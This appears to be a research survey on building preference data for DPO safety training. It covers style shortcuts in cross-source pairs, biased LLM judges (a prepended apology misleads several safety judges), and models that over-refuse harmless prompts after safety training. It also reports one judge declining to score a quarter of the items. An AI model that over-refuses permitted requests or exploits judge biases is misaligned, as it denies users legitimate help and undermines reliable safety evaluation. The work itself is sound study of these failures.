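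This test is easier to interpret than the classifier in the safety experiment because its inputs contain almost no information about whether an answer is correct. But maths answers have unusually rigid formats, and the paper doesn't report the AUROC for the judged pool, so it might also be well above 50%. Curci and colleagues argue that a format required by the task would appear in both responses and so wouldn't help the classifier. That assumes both generators follow the format equally reliably; if the larger model does so more often, the format is partly a sign of quality.

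### What the trained models copied

A cue in the data does harm only if the model learns it. Huang and Goyal tested this with 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, pairing one response from Gemma 2 9B with one from Mistral 7B v0.2 for each prompt. They labelled the same pairs in two ways. For one dataset, they used a reward model to select the chosen response, which was Gemma's in about 70% of pairs. For the other, they always labelled Gemma's response as chosen.

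After training on the second dataset, Llama 2 7B Chat used more emojis, bold text and bullet points. Five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most were emoji tokens, and similar stylistic tokens were more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's. GPT-4o-mini compared the model's answers from before and after training and named the three most prominent differences each time. With the reward model's labels, 28.7% of these differences were improvements in something relevant, such as correctness or helpfulness, compared with 18.8% when Gemma's response was always the chosen one.

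The table gives win rates in per cent on AlpacaEval, corrected for length, and on Arena-Hard. For Gemma 2B, the pairs contained responses from Llama 3 8B and Mistral. In the fixed version, the chosen response always came from Llama.

| Target model | Benchmark | Before DPO | Reward model's labels | Fixed source chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | AlpacaEval | 12.57 | 14.13 | 13.26 |
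| Llama 2 7B Chat | Arena-Hard | 8.90 | 10.55 | 6.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | AlpacaEval | 14.15 | 20.01 | 17.79 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 10.88 | 13.61 | 14.94 |
| Gemma 2B | AlpacaEval | 16.07 | 22.36 | 16.81 |
| Gemma 2B | Arena-Hard | 5.40 | 7.70 | 6.23 |

The reward model's labels did better than the fixed rule's in five of the six comparisons. The texts are identical, so differences in the responses can't explain this. But the fixed rule contradicts the reward model on about 30% of the Gemma and Mistral pairs, so the rule's labels are probably less accurate as well as easier to predict. The experiment with fixed sources by He and colleagues avoided this problem, because a judge's scores supported the labels.

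A smaller maths experiment more closely resembles the cross-source pairs in the safety data. Huang and Goyal trained Llama 2 7B Chat to prefer human solutions to GSM8K problems over its own. Its accuracy fell from 23.88% to 18.20%, and it began to write repetitive text full of meaningless calculations. Digits were more common in the human solutions, and the model learned to produce more of them. Wrong labels are an unlikely cause, because the model solved under a quarter of such problems before this training, so the human solution was usually better.

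### Three controls on the safety data

Wang and colleagues tried to find out which superficial difference mattered for safety. They used the human-chosen pairs, whose rejected responses came from the target model. The ASR before any control was 0.51. They don't name the target model, but 0.51 is Llama 2's figure in the main experiment. They made three changes, each on its own:

- **Length:** The target model's responses were longer on average than the chosen ones. With the average lengths made similar, ASR was 0.49.
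- **Format:** The target model's responses contained debris such as markers for missing input, speaker labels and list symbols. With these removed, ASR was 0.60.
- **Relevance:** GPT-4 rated how closely each response addressed the prompt, from 1 to 5. With only equally rated pairs kept, ASR was 0.53.

With 100 test requests, each change has a standard error of about 0.07, so none of the three is clearly different from zero. The 95% interval for length runs from a fall of 0.16 to a rise of 0.12, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a complete fix. On Llama 2, the same chosen responses gave an ASR of 0.22 when paired with PKU-SafeRLHF's original rejected responses.

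The controls are evidence against length, format and relevance as the main cause, but they don't refute the shortcut explanation, because removing one cue leaves the others in place. Sun and colleagues found that such controls only slightly reduced how often a classifier could identify which of four instruction-tuned models had written a response. Its accuracy was 96.3% without controls, 93.0% when they asked the models for at most 100 words in one paragraph, and 91.4% when they asked for plain text. Wang and colleagues don't report separability after any of their controls. If their classifier could still separate the pairs almost perfectly, the shortcut explanation would predict the results they found.

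For the same reason, the controls don't support the explanation either. Wang and colleagues suggest that "more complex, latent factors" are responsible. That may be true, but we can't test the explanation if we treat every failed control as evidence of another hidden cue.

The relevance control may also have removed useful pairs. If GPT-4 rates a refusal as less relevant than a harmful answer, matching the ratings favours pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply. None of the controls corrected wrong labels. Wang and colleagues did not run such controls on pooled candidates, where the ASR was already much lower and the cause may be different.

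### How to isolate the shortcut

In the safety experiment, almost everything else changes along with separability. The pairs that use GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones also have unchecked labels, and their rejected responses always come from the target model. They probably also differ from self-generated pairs in how often exactly one response refuses, and in the quality of the chosen responses, which Pan and colleagues consider the main influence on DPO. Higher-quality chosen responses should have helped the GPT-4o pairs, but any of the other differences could raise ASR even if the model ignored style.

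A single model could rewrite both responses in every cross-source pair so that their styles match, but this may not remove the cue to their source. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) used a classifier to tell which of seven models had written a passage. Its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 96.7% after translation into another language and back, to 53.1% after paraphrasing and to 29.0% after style transfer. A different classifier fell from 96.0% to 9.4% after style transfer. That is below the roughly 14% expected from guessing, so the rewriting seems to have misled that classifier, and a new one trained on the rewritten text might do much better. Sun and colleagues could still identify the source over 90% of the time after another model had rephrased or translated the responses.

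Adding a cue would be easier than removing one. The experimenter could start from self-generated pairs in which a judge has confirmed that the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies. A single model would then rewrite every response in one of two styles, such as plain paragraphs or bullet points under headings, without changing whether it refuses. In one dataset, the experimenter would assign each response's style at random. In the other, every chosen response would have headings and every rejected one would have plain paragraphs. Repeating the experiment with the two styles swapped would check whether headings themselves affect safety.

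The prompts, the labels and the rewriting model would be the same in both datasets, so only the link between style and label would differ. If the models trained on the second dataset had a clearly higher ASR when tested over several training runs and on many more than 100 requests, that would show the shortcut was a cause of the harm. To measure the effect of wrong labels separately, the experimenter could keep the random styles and reverse the labels on a fifth of the pairs.

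## How labelling errors differ between generators

The cross-source pairs in the safety experiment may have failed because many of their labels were wrong about safety, which is a simpler explanation than style. A fixed rule determined every label in those pairs, whereas a reward model or a person compared the two responses in all the other data. Because the source of the responses and the labelling method changed together, the ASRs alone can't separate the two explanations.

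### Labels from a rule

The target model might decline the grandmother request, while GPT-4o warns the user that nobody should share a PIN but then drafts a friendly message asking for it. A rule that always chooses GPT-4o's response and rejects the target model's would then lead DPO to make the target model more likely to help and less likely to refuse.

How often this happens depends on each model's refusal rate. The first two rows below use the invented refusal rates from earlier, and the third is a new example. The calculation again assumes that the two models refuse independently.

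| Chosen source refuses | Target model refuses | Only the chosen response refuses (label right) | Only the rejected response refuses (label wrong) | Both refuse or both comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 57% | 2% | 41% |
| 95% | 80% | 19% | 4% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 24% | 24% | 52% |

If GPT-4o is as cautious as in the first two rows, the rule rarely prefers the wrong response. Its bigger weakness is that in a large share of pairs, the responses don't differ in refusal, so the model has no such difference to learn from. As the target model gets safer, errors rise from 3% to 17% of the pairs in which exactly one response refuses. In the last row, the label is no better than chance. The human-chosen pairs may have been closer to that case, since small Alpaca models wrote their chosen responses.

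This counts against wrong labels as the main cause of the high ASRs. If wrong labels were the main cause, the human-chosen pairs should have done much worse than the GPT-4o pairs, but the mean ASRs were 0.57 and 0.54. Wang and colleagues don't report how often each source refused, so the argument relies on GPT-4o being more cautious than the Alpaca models, which is very likely. He and colleagues' experiment with fixed sources also counts against wrong labels. A judge's scores supported its labels and the damage still appeared, though that damage was to general abilities.

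A rule that always prefers the larger model's response can also be right for one kind of prompt and wrong for another. When Geng and colleagues tested the safety of the models that wrote their pairs, Qwen 2.5 3B scored higher than the 1.5B version on refusing plain harmful requests (87.4 against 82.1) but much lower on resisting jailbreaks (57.6 against 71.1). The rule would therefore tend to pick the safer response to a plain request but the less safe response to a jailbreak.

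### Judges that favour related models

A reward model or LLM judge at least compares the two responses, but its mistakes may favour some generators more than others. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on text from a model related to the judge. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then had the three larger models judge the fine-tuned copies against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. They repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 14B in place of Mistral 7B.

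The leakage score compares two judges. For example, if GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's excess is 10/50, or 20%. The score is the mean of this excess and the equivalent figure for Gemini and its student. For the Mistral students, it was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. Both large scores involve Gemini, so the bias seems to depend on how much the two judges' preferences differ, and a judge doesn't automatically favour its own student.

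The bias was weaker when the judge and the generator were different models from the same company. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are from the same series as the generators, and to 2.8% when the judges were from older series. It was also weaker under DPO, at 5.2%. In that test the related models only labelled pairs of training responses and didn't write them, so a judge's preferences can evidently pass through labels alone, but not strongly.

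Style explains part of the bias. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to neutralise their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the format had nearly the same effect. The judges identified their own students' answers at about chance level, so the bias didn't come from recognising them, though a small trained classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time.

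The most direct evidence of unequal labelling errors comes from a further test by Li and colleagues, in which GPT-4 judged pairs of responses that people had already labelled. One response in each pair came from a model they count as GPT-4's student, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They calculated how often GPT-4 chose the student's response when people had preferred the other one, and how often it made the opposite mistake. The first error rate was higher by 17.8, presumably in percentage points. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a held-out set of examples cut the difference to 7.3, but paraphrasing the responses didn't reduce it. They published no figures for an unrelated judge on the same pairs, so some of the difference could come from a preference for the students' writing style that other judges share.

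Although these comparisons used chat rather than safety data, a GPT judge would probably choose GPT-4o's responses too often from a pool that includes them. That would strengthen the link between GPT-4o's style and the chosen label, even though the judge had read every pair.

### How well judges score refusals

Judges usually recognise a plain refusal. Researchers often report agreement as kappa (κ), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), two LLM judges each reached a κ above 0.89 with a human expert on 1,540 responses. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found a κ of about 0.98 among three judges on whether a model had refused to translate or summarise a text. Their κ fell to between 0.75 and 0.80 on whether the model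 had added a warning, and they agreed only coarsely on quality.

Labelling errors are more common in less obvious cases. According to *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet often missed implicit refusals, in which a model avoids the harmful content without saying so. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a model gave a step-by-step procedure for running a deepfake advertising campaign, and the judge found the answer acceptable because it ended with a short section on ethics. A judge's errors can also go mostly in one direction. The judge in *PowerBench* (2026) disagreed with a second judge on 151 of 2,880 responses, and in 133 of those only the PowerBench judge labelled the response a refusal.

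A preference label requires deciding which of two responses is safer, which is harder than spotting a refusal. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 LLM judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to safety prompts, each labelled by three trained annotators. The judges agreed with the annotators' majority on 62% to 71% of the pairs, and every judge scored below 60% on self-harm. The judges could also declare a tie, so a disagreement isn't always a reversed label, but these error rates are far higher than those for spotting refusals.

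They then tested how easily an apology could mislead the judges. They added "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of a response and asked the judges whether the original or the edited version was safer. The right answer was always a tie, because a harmful response that opens with an apology is still harmful. In a second test, they added the apology to all of one model's responses and measured how much its win rate against another model changed.

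| Judge | Net preference for the apologising copy (%) | Change in win rate between two models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The second test is closer to real labelling, and the effect there was much smaller. It still matters for mixed data because generators differ in how often they apologise. If GPT-4o opens its partial answers with an apology and a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't, a judge like GPT-4 Turbo will wrongly choose GPT-4o's response more often than it wrongly chooses the smaller model's. Changing the order of the two responses had a larger effect on some judges, up to 29 points, but a developer can cancel that by asking the judge twice, swapping the order the second time. A panel of three judges with opposing biases reduced the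 effect of apologies but didn't remove it.

Length seems to matter less for safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model reword responses to be longer without changing their meaning, which changed win rates by less than 2.5 points. The evidence for a length bias is stronger in general chat. When Geng and colleagues replaced their size rule with GPT-4o's labels, the trained model's answers were about 200 characters longer. They suspect that GPT-4o favours longer responses.

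The judges in the apology test date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may do better, but *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias, including length, and found Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a strong reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, highly susceptible to several.

A judge can also fail to give a label. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined to score a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none of them. A developer who drops unscored pairs from safety data could easily lose the most sensitive prompts.

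### Labels from people

Human labels avoid a judge's bias towards related models, but people disagree about safety too. Annotators in *PowerBench* only had to decide whether each of 60 responses was a refusal, and their agreement with the majority of the other annotators ranged from κ = 0.57 to 0.93. A 2023 estimate cited by Geng and colleagues puts GPT-4's agreement with human annotators on general prompts at about 65%. That is close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers on HH-RLHF, so low agreement between a judge and a person doesn't show which of them is wrong.

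High agreement with people can also be misleading. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most of the safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge can agree with people just by looking for apologies. Command R Plus, the judge least affected by apologies, didn't have the highest agreement with people.

The main advantage of synthetic labels is price. Labelling the Tülu 3 preference data with GPT-4o cost roughly $10,000 for about 271,000 prompts, or under 4 cents per prompt. A person paid $15 an hour who spent one minute on each prompt would cost 25 cents per prompt, and three people would cost 75 cents. A size rule costs nothing once the responses exist.

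It is unclear whether human labels produce safer models. In the safety experiment, the human-labelled data gave a higher mean attack success rate than self-generated data labelled by a reward model, but the two datasets also contained different responses. Wang and colleagues could have compared the two labellers on identical text by having their reward model relabel the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs.

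### When unequal errors do the most damage

Suppose a developer merges two preference datasets of equal size, in which every pair contains one refusal and one harmful answer. The preference label is wrong in 5% of the first dataset's pairs and 35% of the second's, so it is wrong in 20% of the merged pairs.

If a share e of the labels is wrong and every pair has the same margin m in favour of the refusal, the average DPO loss is

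L = −(1 − e) log σ(m) − e log σ(−m)

This is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − e, or m = log((1 − e)/e), which is the log-odds that a label is right. The best margin is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the cleaner dataset alone, 0.62 for the noisier one, and log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the mixture. Adding the noisier data more than halves the preference for refusing.

The calculation assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss, that the errors are random within each dataset, and that the model can't tell from the text which dataset a pair came from. A short DPO run may stop well before reaching these margins. At the first step, correct labels push the model towards refusing and wrong ones push it away equally hard, so the net push is proportional to 1 − 2e, which is 0.9 for the cleaner dataset and 0.6 for the mixture. Random errors slow learning but don't reverse it unless more than half the labels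 are wrong.

Errors tied to a generator's style can do more harm than random errors. Suppose each pair comes from a pool of two generators, one of which always uses headings. In half the pairs the refusal has the headings, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time. In the other half the harmful answer has them, and the judge is wrong 35% of the time. The overall error rate is again 20%, but because the headings are part of the responses, the model can learn a margin of 2.94 for the first half and 0.62 for the second. A linear model would fit these margins with a weight of 1.78 on refusing and 1.16 on using headings. When the harmful answer has headings, the preference for refusing is less than half of what it would be with random errors at the same overall rate.

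If the judge's error rate in the second half rises to 55%, the overall rate is only 30%, but the margin in that half falls to −0.20. The model then slightly prefers a harmful answer with headings to a plain refusal, whereas random errors at the same 30% rate would have left a margin of 0.85 in favour of refusing. Style-tied errors are therefore worse than random ones when they are concentrated in a kind of pair that the model can distinguish, and once most labels of that kind are wrong, they train the model to prefer the harmful answer. Curci and colleagues' result that pooling weakens style cues does not apply here, because it assumes that the judge's labels do not depend on style.

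The training loss in the safety experiment helps to distinguish random labelling errors from errors caused by a labelling rule. If 20% of labels were wrong at random, the average loss on new pairs couldn't fall below about 0.50. On the GPT-4o pairs it fell almost to zero within a few steps, so random errors must have been rare. The loss can still fall this low when a rule mislabels pairs consistently. Whenever GPT-4o helps and the target model refuses, the label is wrong about safety, but the model can predict it perfectly from GPT-4o's style.

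## Reports from model developers and changes in refusal after training

Teams that train models for release usually report which preference data they chose but rarely test alternatives. One team compared human-written refusals with the model's own and preferred the model's, but published no figures. Another team made four models safer by training them on cross-source pairs, the type of data that did worst in the safety experiment. A separate study found that training unrelated to safety can remove many of a model's refusals.

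### Prompting one model to write both responses

A model that complies with a harmful request can often still write a refusal if a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, tells it to. The Chinese video platform Bilibili used this method to make safety pairs for Index-1.9B-Chat, a model with 1.9 billion parameters. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two schemes. In one, the chosen response was a refusal from a human-written collection, and the rejected response was the model's own. In the other, the model wrote the chosen refusal itself under a system prompt.

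They adopted the second scheme. According to their report, the human refusals inflated the refusal rate and caused catastrophic forgetting (the loss of abilities learned earlier), while the model's own refusals had neither effect. This comparison is closer to a test of human-written safety data than Wang and colleagues' experiment, where models wrote every response. But the report gives no refusal rates and no measure of the forgetting. Its only scores from before and after DPO come from a general test of about 300 prompts, and they cover the finished model, not the rejected scheme.

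Li and colleagues blame the high perplexity of the human refusals under the fine-tuned model, though they don't report how high it was. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. This explanation is plausible because, when training raises a token's probability, the push on that token's score is proportional to one minus its current probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets about ten times the push of one with a probability of 0.9. Training on unfamiliar wording thus changes the model more, including in ways unrelated to refusing.

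The one example pair in the report suggests another cause. Both responses refuse a request for instructions to create a computer virus. The human-written one contains an apology, a statement that the assistant can't answer for now and an invitation to ask another question, so it would fit any request. The model's own refusal explains the damage that viruses do and suggests antivirus software and backups. A model trained on the generic refusal can learn to give it regardless of the request, and so over-refuse. Human refusals written for each request might have worked just as well as the model's own, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of who wrote the refusals from the effect of how specific they were.

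Researchers at Amazon had the opposite problem, because all of their model's responses were too safe. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct to reason about safety policies before answering. They then sampled several responses to each of 3,000 new prompts and had a safety classifier pick the best and the worst. Both followed the policies closely and differed very little from each other. Razin and colleagues had the same shortage of contrast when most of their pairs contained two refusals.

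Kumarage and colleagues used a second language model, which they call an "ear-whisperer", to make the rejected responses worse. It writes a misleading belief, which they add to the prompt before the target model answers. The chosen response comes from the ordinary prompt. The method produced a much wider gap in how well the two responses followed the policies. The researchers expect it to work less well on models with strong safety training, which are harder to mislead.

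Bilibili's and Amazon's schemes both use self-generated data, but the trained model could still learn a shortcut. One model given two prompts can behave like two generators, so any habit that the system prompt encourages, such as ending with a helpful suggestion, could show which response is preferred. Neither team reports how easily a classifier could tell the preferred responses from the rejected ones.

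### Selecting pairs from ordinary samples

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, used no special prompts to generate preference data for their family of open Japanese models. They sampled four responses to each prompt from the model in training and had the open model gpt-oss-120b score them. They built a separate dataset for each of their two models, which have 8 and 32 billion parameters. The paper describes this method but doesn't compare it with using pairs from other sources.

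The judge scored responses to most prompts for helpfulness, from 1 to 10. It scored responses to a set of safety prompts from 1 to 5, using separate instructions. The best response became the chosen one and the worst the rejected one, provided that their scores differed by at least 2 points for helpfulness or 1 for safety. The best response also had to score above 6 for helpfulness or above 3 for safety, so that it wasn't merely the less bad of the two. This requirement addresses Bai and colleagues' criticism of their own harmlessness data.

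Liu and colleagues also dropped every pair in which one answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This limits how much the lengths can differ, but it doesn't control which answer is longer. If the chosen answer were always 40% longer, every pair would pass and length would still predict every label. In safety data the limit may also discard the most useful pairs, because a two-sentence refusal is often much shorter than the rejected harmful answer.

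Few safety pairs survived these filters. The 8-billion-parameter model's dataset had 1,193 out of 154,561 pairs, and the larger model's had 1,327 out of 144,131, so safety made up less than 1% of each. Of the smaller model's safety pairs, 702 came from responses at low reasoning effort, 264 at medium and 227 at high. If all three settings started with the same prompts, longer reasoning probably made the four drafts more alike in safety, which left fewer pairs to choose from.

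The judge had also written most of the responses used for the models' supervised fine-tuning. Li, Sun and colleagues' work on preference leakage gives some reason to worry that a judge will favour its "students", the models trained on its outputs. Here both responses in a pair come from the same student, so a general preference for students can't affect which one the judge picks. The judge could still favour the response that sounds more like its own writing.

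On a Japanese safety test scored from 1 to 5, the finished models, which were trained on self-generated pairs, got 3.69 and 3.70 at medium reasoning effort. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got 3.55 and GPT-4o got 4.00. Without scores from before DPO, we can't tell what the preference data contributed.

### Cross-source pairs that improved safety

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) took every chosen response from other models and every rejected response from the target model. Their models became safer, although the same arrangement gave the highest attack success rates in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

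The targets were the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct and the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5 Instruct. The team built training prompts by taking dangerous requests from public datasets and wrapping them in jailbreaks, such as a fictional story or a request for a technical report. They kept only the prompts that drew an unsafe answer from the target model, so each target had its own dataset, of 2,153 to 6,410 pairs. They used a safe answer from Mistral 7B as the chosen response or, if there was none, a safe answer from Microsoft's Phi 3 Small.

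After DPO, the attack success rate fell by 10 to 30% (apparently percentage points) on topics and jailbreaks absent from the training data. Most of the drop came from the first 2,000 pairs, except on Qwen 7B, which kept improving steadily. Llama 8B became safer than Qwen 72B after about 1,000 pairs. The number of pairs mattered more than the variety of topics or jailbreaks.

In these pairs the source predicts the label perfectly, as it does in Wang and colleagues' cross-source data. A perfect style cue therefore doesn't always stop a model from learning about safety. The obvious difference is that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues required every pair to contain one safe and one unsafe response. Apart from mistakes in sorting the answers, safety also predicts the label every time, so the model can learn style and safety together. In the earlier example with GPT-4o, refusal predicted the label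 only 77.5% of the time.

This suggests that the main fault in Wang and colleagues' cross-source pairs was a lack of real safety contrast, but other differences could matter too. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' four target models had already had safety training from Meta and Alibaba, so the new training may only have had to extend their existing refusals to cover disguised requests. Wang and colleagues' models had been through one pass of supervised fine-tuning. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also didn't test self-generated pairs, which might have worked better still with the same contrast.

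Their safety scores come from Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels responses safe or unsafe. Five of the researchers checked its labels on 1,000 responses and agreed with them 77.67% of the time when they were certain, slightly more often than they agreed with one another (75.48%). Classifier error is unlikely to explain a drop of 30 points, but it could explain a drop of a few points.

### Over-refusal after safety training

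Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also measured over-refusal, using harmless prompts from *OR-Bench* that sound harmful. Refusal rates stayed fairly stable on three of the four models with up to about 6,500 pairs. But the rate for Llama 70B, the safest of the four, rose sharply after 2,000 pairs and passed 20% at close to 4,000, on both the main set of prompts and the hard subset.

They then trained two of the models on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. At 50,000, Llama 8B refused up to 35% of the main set and 70% of the hard subset, while Qwen 72B's refusal rate hardly changed at any dataset size. The extra examples came from other datasets and had no safety labels, so the type of data changed along with the amount. If many of the added pairs lacked an unsafe rejected response, the model could have learned from them how to word a refusal but not when to refuse.

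Multiple-choice tests missed much of the damage. Llama 70B kept its score on a standard suite of these tests but did far worse when it had to write out its answers to exam questions. The second test measured word overlap with the correct answer, which falls when a model refuses but also when it only changes its style.

More surprisingly, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing safe requests into the safety data, although pairing harmless prompts with helpful chosen responses seems the natural way to teach a model when not to refuse. Their advice may hold for lowering the attack success rate with a few thousand pairs, but a developer who trains on much more data has good reason to test it again.

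Over-refusal can also appear before DPO, during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rejected responses. Kumarage and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 9,000 examples, about half of them safety prompts. One version of each model learned the safe responses that came with the public datasets. The other learned reasoning and responses from a multi-agent system, in which several copies of Mixtral 8x22B discuss the safety policies. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

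| Model and training data | Safe answers to real users' unsafe prompts | Safe answers to jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, before | 31.00 | 51.09 | 98.80 | 35.42 |
| Original responses | 33.50 | 67.01 | 87.60 | 31.38 |
| Agents' reasoning | 85.95 | 94.04 | 91.84 | 34.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, before | 95.50 | 72.84 | 99.20 | 75.78 |
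| Original responses | 59.42 | 59.48 | 98.00 | 55.73 |
| Agents' reasoning | 96.50 | 95.39 | 93.60 | 60.52 |

Training on the original responses made Qwen much less safe, even though the responses were safe. This is a clear case of outside data damaging a model that already refused well. But the agents' responses, which also came from outside, made the same model safer. Content evidently mattered more than origin, though the two datasets differ in too many ways (reasoning, length, quality) to tell from the table which part of the content was responsible.

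Qwen also lost 15 to 20 points on exam questions with either dataset. Kumarage and colleagues attribute the losses to catastrophic forgetting and more refusals. Bilibili reported the same two harms without giving figures. Here, both appeared after fine-tuning on responses from other models. Kumarage and colleagues did not train a version on Qwen's own responses, so their results don't show how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar text.

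### Refusals lost in general preference training

Safety pairs usually make up only part of the preference data, and the rest can counteract them. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, measured refusal of harmful requests before and after training that didn't target safety. They copied an early version of OLMo 2 1B, taken after 49 billion tokens of pre-training, into several branches and trained each branch on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text. They then gave every branch the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals.

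One of the two main branches was trained on ordinary web text and the other on safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. After fine-tuning, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%, averaged over three benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points each branch's refusal rate then fell, averaged over three training runs.

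| Further training | Web branch | Safety branch |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, number puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, so its pairs come from many models. UltraFeedback's responses also come from a large pool of models. Refusals fell in both branches, but Lu and colleagues never varied the number of models, so this doesn't show that it was the cause.

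The two reinforcement learning tasks are better evidence on this point because they used no preference pairs and no responses from other models. A program checked whether the model's own answer to an arithmetic problem was correct. The web branch still lost more of its refusals than it did when trained on Chatbot Arena data, so mixing sources is not necessary for the loss. A simpler explanation is that nothing in any of these runs rewarded refusing, so the model refused less often as it learned something else. To isolate the effect of the number of sources, a researcher would need to compare training on responses from one generator with training on responses from many, keeping the prompts, the judge and the amount of training the same.

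Shorter training could explain most of why refusal fell less with Chatbot Arena data than with UltraFeedback, so the difference doesn't show that human votes are safer than GPT-4's scores. The Chatbot Arena run had about 160 updates, against 469 for UltraFeedback. For every hundred updates, the web branch's refusal fell by about 6 points with the human votes and about 7 with UltraFeedback.

Losses this large may occur only in small models early in pre-training. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment starting from a version of the same model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. After DPO on UltraFeedback, its web branch still refused 99.7% of the requests in AdvBench, 70.9% of those in BeaverTails and 84.7% of the unsafe ones in XSTest. Geng and colleagues likewise found that general preference data barely changed how often an 8-billion-parameter model refused plain harmful requests, although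 the model became easier to jailbreak.

Fewer refusals also don't always mean more harm. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by stock phrases, and a second classifier, WildGuard, confirmed the difference between the branches. But when they used WildGuard to judge whether the answers were harmful, the branches differed at most weakly. Compared with the web branch, the safety branch's refusal rate fell 13.5 points less on *OR-Bench*'s hard harmless prompts and 11.3 points less on its toxic ones, so the safety branch was more inclined to refuse in general but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

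The branches had almost the same refusal and general ability after fine-tuning, but lost 32 and 24 points after DPO on identical pairs. The order of the earlier training text also mattered. DPO lowered refusal on AdvBench by 12.7 points in a branch trained on safety text and then web text from another collection, but by 2.6 points when the order was reversed. A ranking of preference data sources from one starting model may therefore not hold for another, even if the two models score the same before DPO.

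## Tests of filtering, relabelling and weighting

Instead of generating new pairs, a developer who already has preference data from several models can discard some pairs, correct their labels, weight them differently or change the DPO loss. Most of the remedies below beat ordinary DPO on some measure of safety. Keeping only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, among the simplest remedies, did very well. But most of the safety tests used data from a few closely related generators, and no experiment compared its remedy with training on self-generated pairs.

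### Selecting pairs that point in different directions

In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) selected 30,000 pairs (11.6%) from a mixture of five safety datasets containing about 259,000. The largest dataset was CValues, with 130,575 pairs. The others were PKU-SafeRLHF, HH-RLHF, Safer-Instruct and Egida, the cross-source jailbreak data from Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues.

The selection has five steps:

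1. Run a frozen copy of the target model over both responses in each pair and average its final-layer hidden embeddings over each response. Subtract the rejected response's average from the chosen one's. The result, z, is the pair's direction.
2. In each dataset, find the 50 directions along which the pairs vary most. The 50 from the largest dataset become the shared directions, or "anchor".
3. Remove from the other datasets' directions everything that the anchor already covers. This leaves "residual" directions peculiar to each dataset.
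4. Measure how far each pair extends along the anchor directions and its own dataset's residual ones, and square the results to get a list of features φ. Shrink the residual features of pairs that are unusual for their dataset. The length of φ is the pair's strength, q.
5. Add pairs one at a time, favouring strong pairs that differ from those already selected.

The last step uses a table L with one row and one column per selected pair. The entry for pairs i and j is

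L_ij = q_i q_j exp( −‖φ_i − φ_j‖² / 2σ² )

where σ here is a width setting, and the exponential is 1 for identical pairs and near 0 for very different ones. The determinant of L is large when the selected pairs are strong and dissimilar. At each step, the method picks the pair with the highest value of 0.1 q plus 0.9 times the increase in the determinant's logarithm.

Suppose the only pair selected so far has a strength of 1. Candidate A also has a strength of 1 and a similarity of 0.14 to that pair, so adding it gives a determinant of 1 − 0.14² = 0.98. Candidate B has a strength of 1.2 but a similarity of 0.96, so adding it gives 1.2² × (1 − 0.96²) = 0.11. A scores about 0.08 and B about −1.84, so the method selects A, which is weaker but much less similar to the pair already selected.

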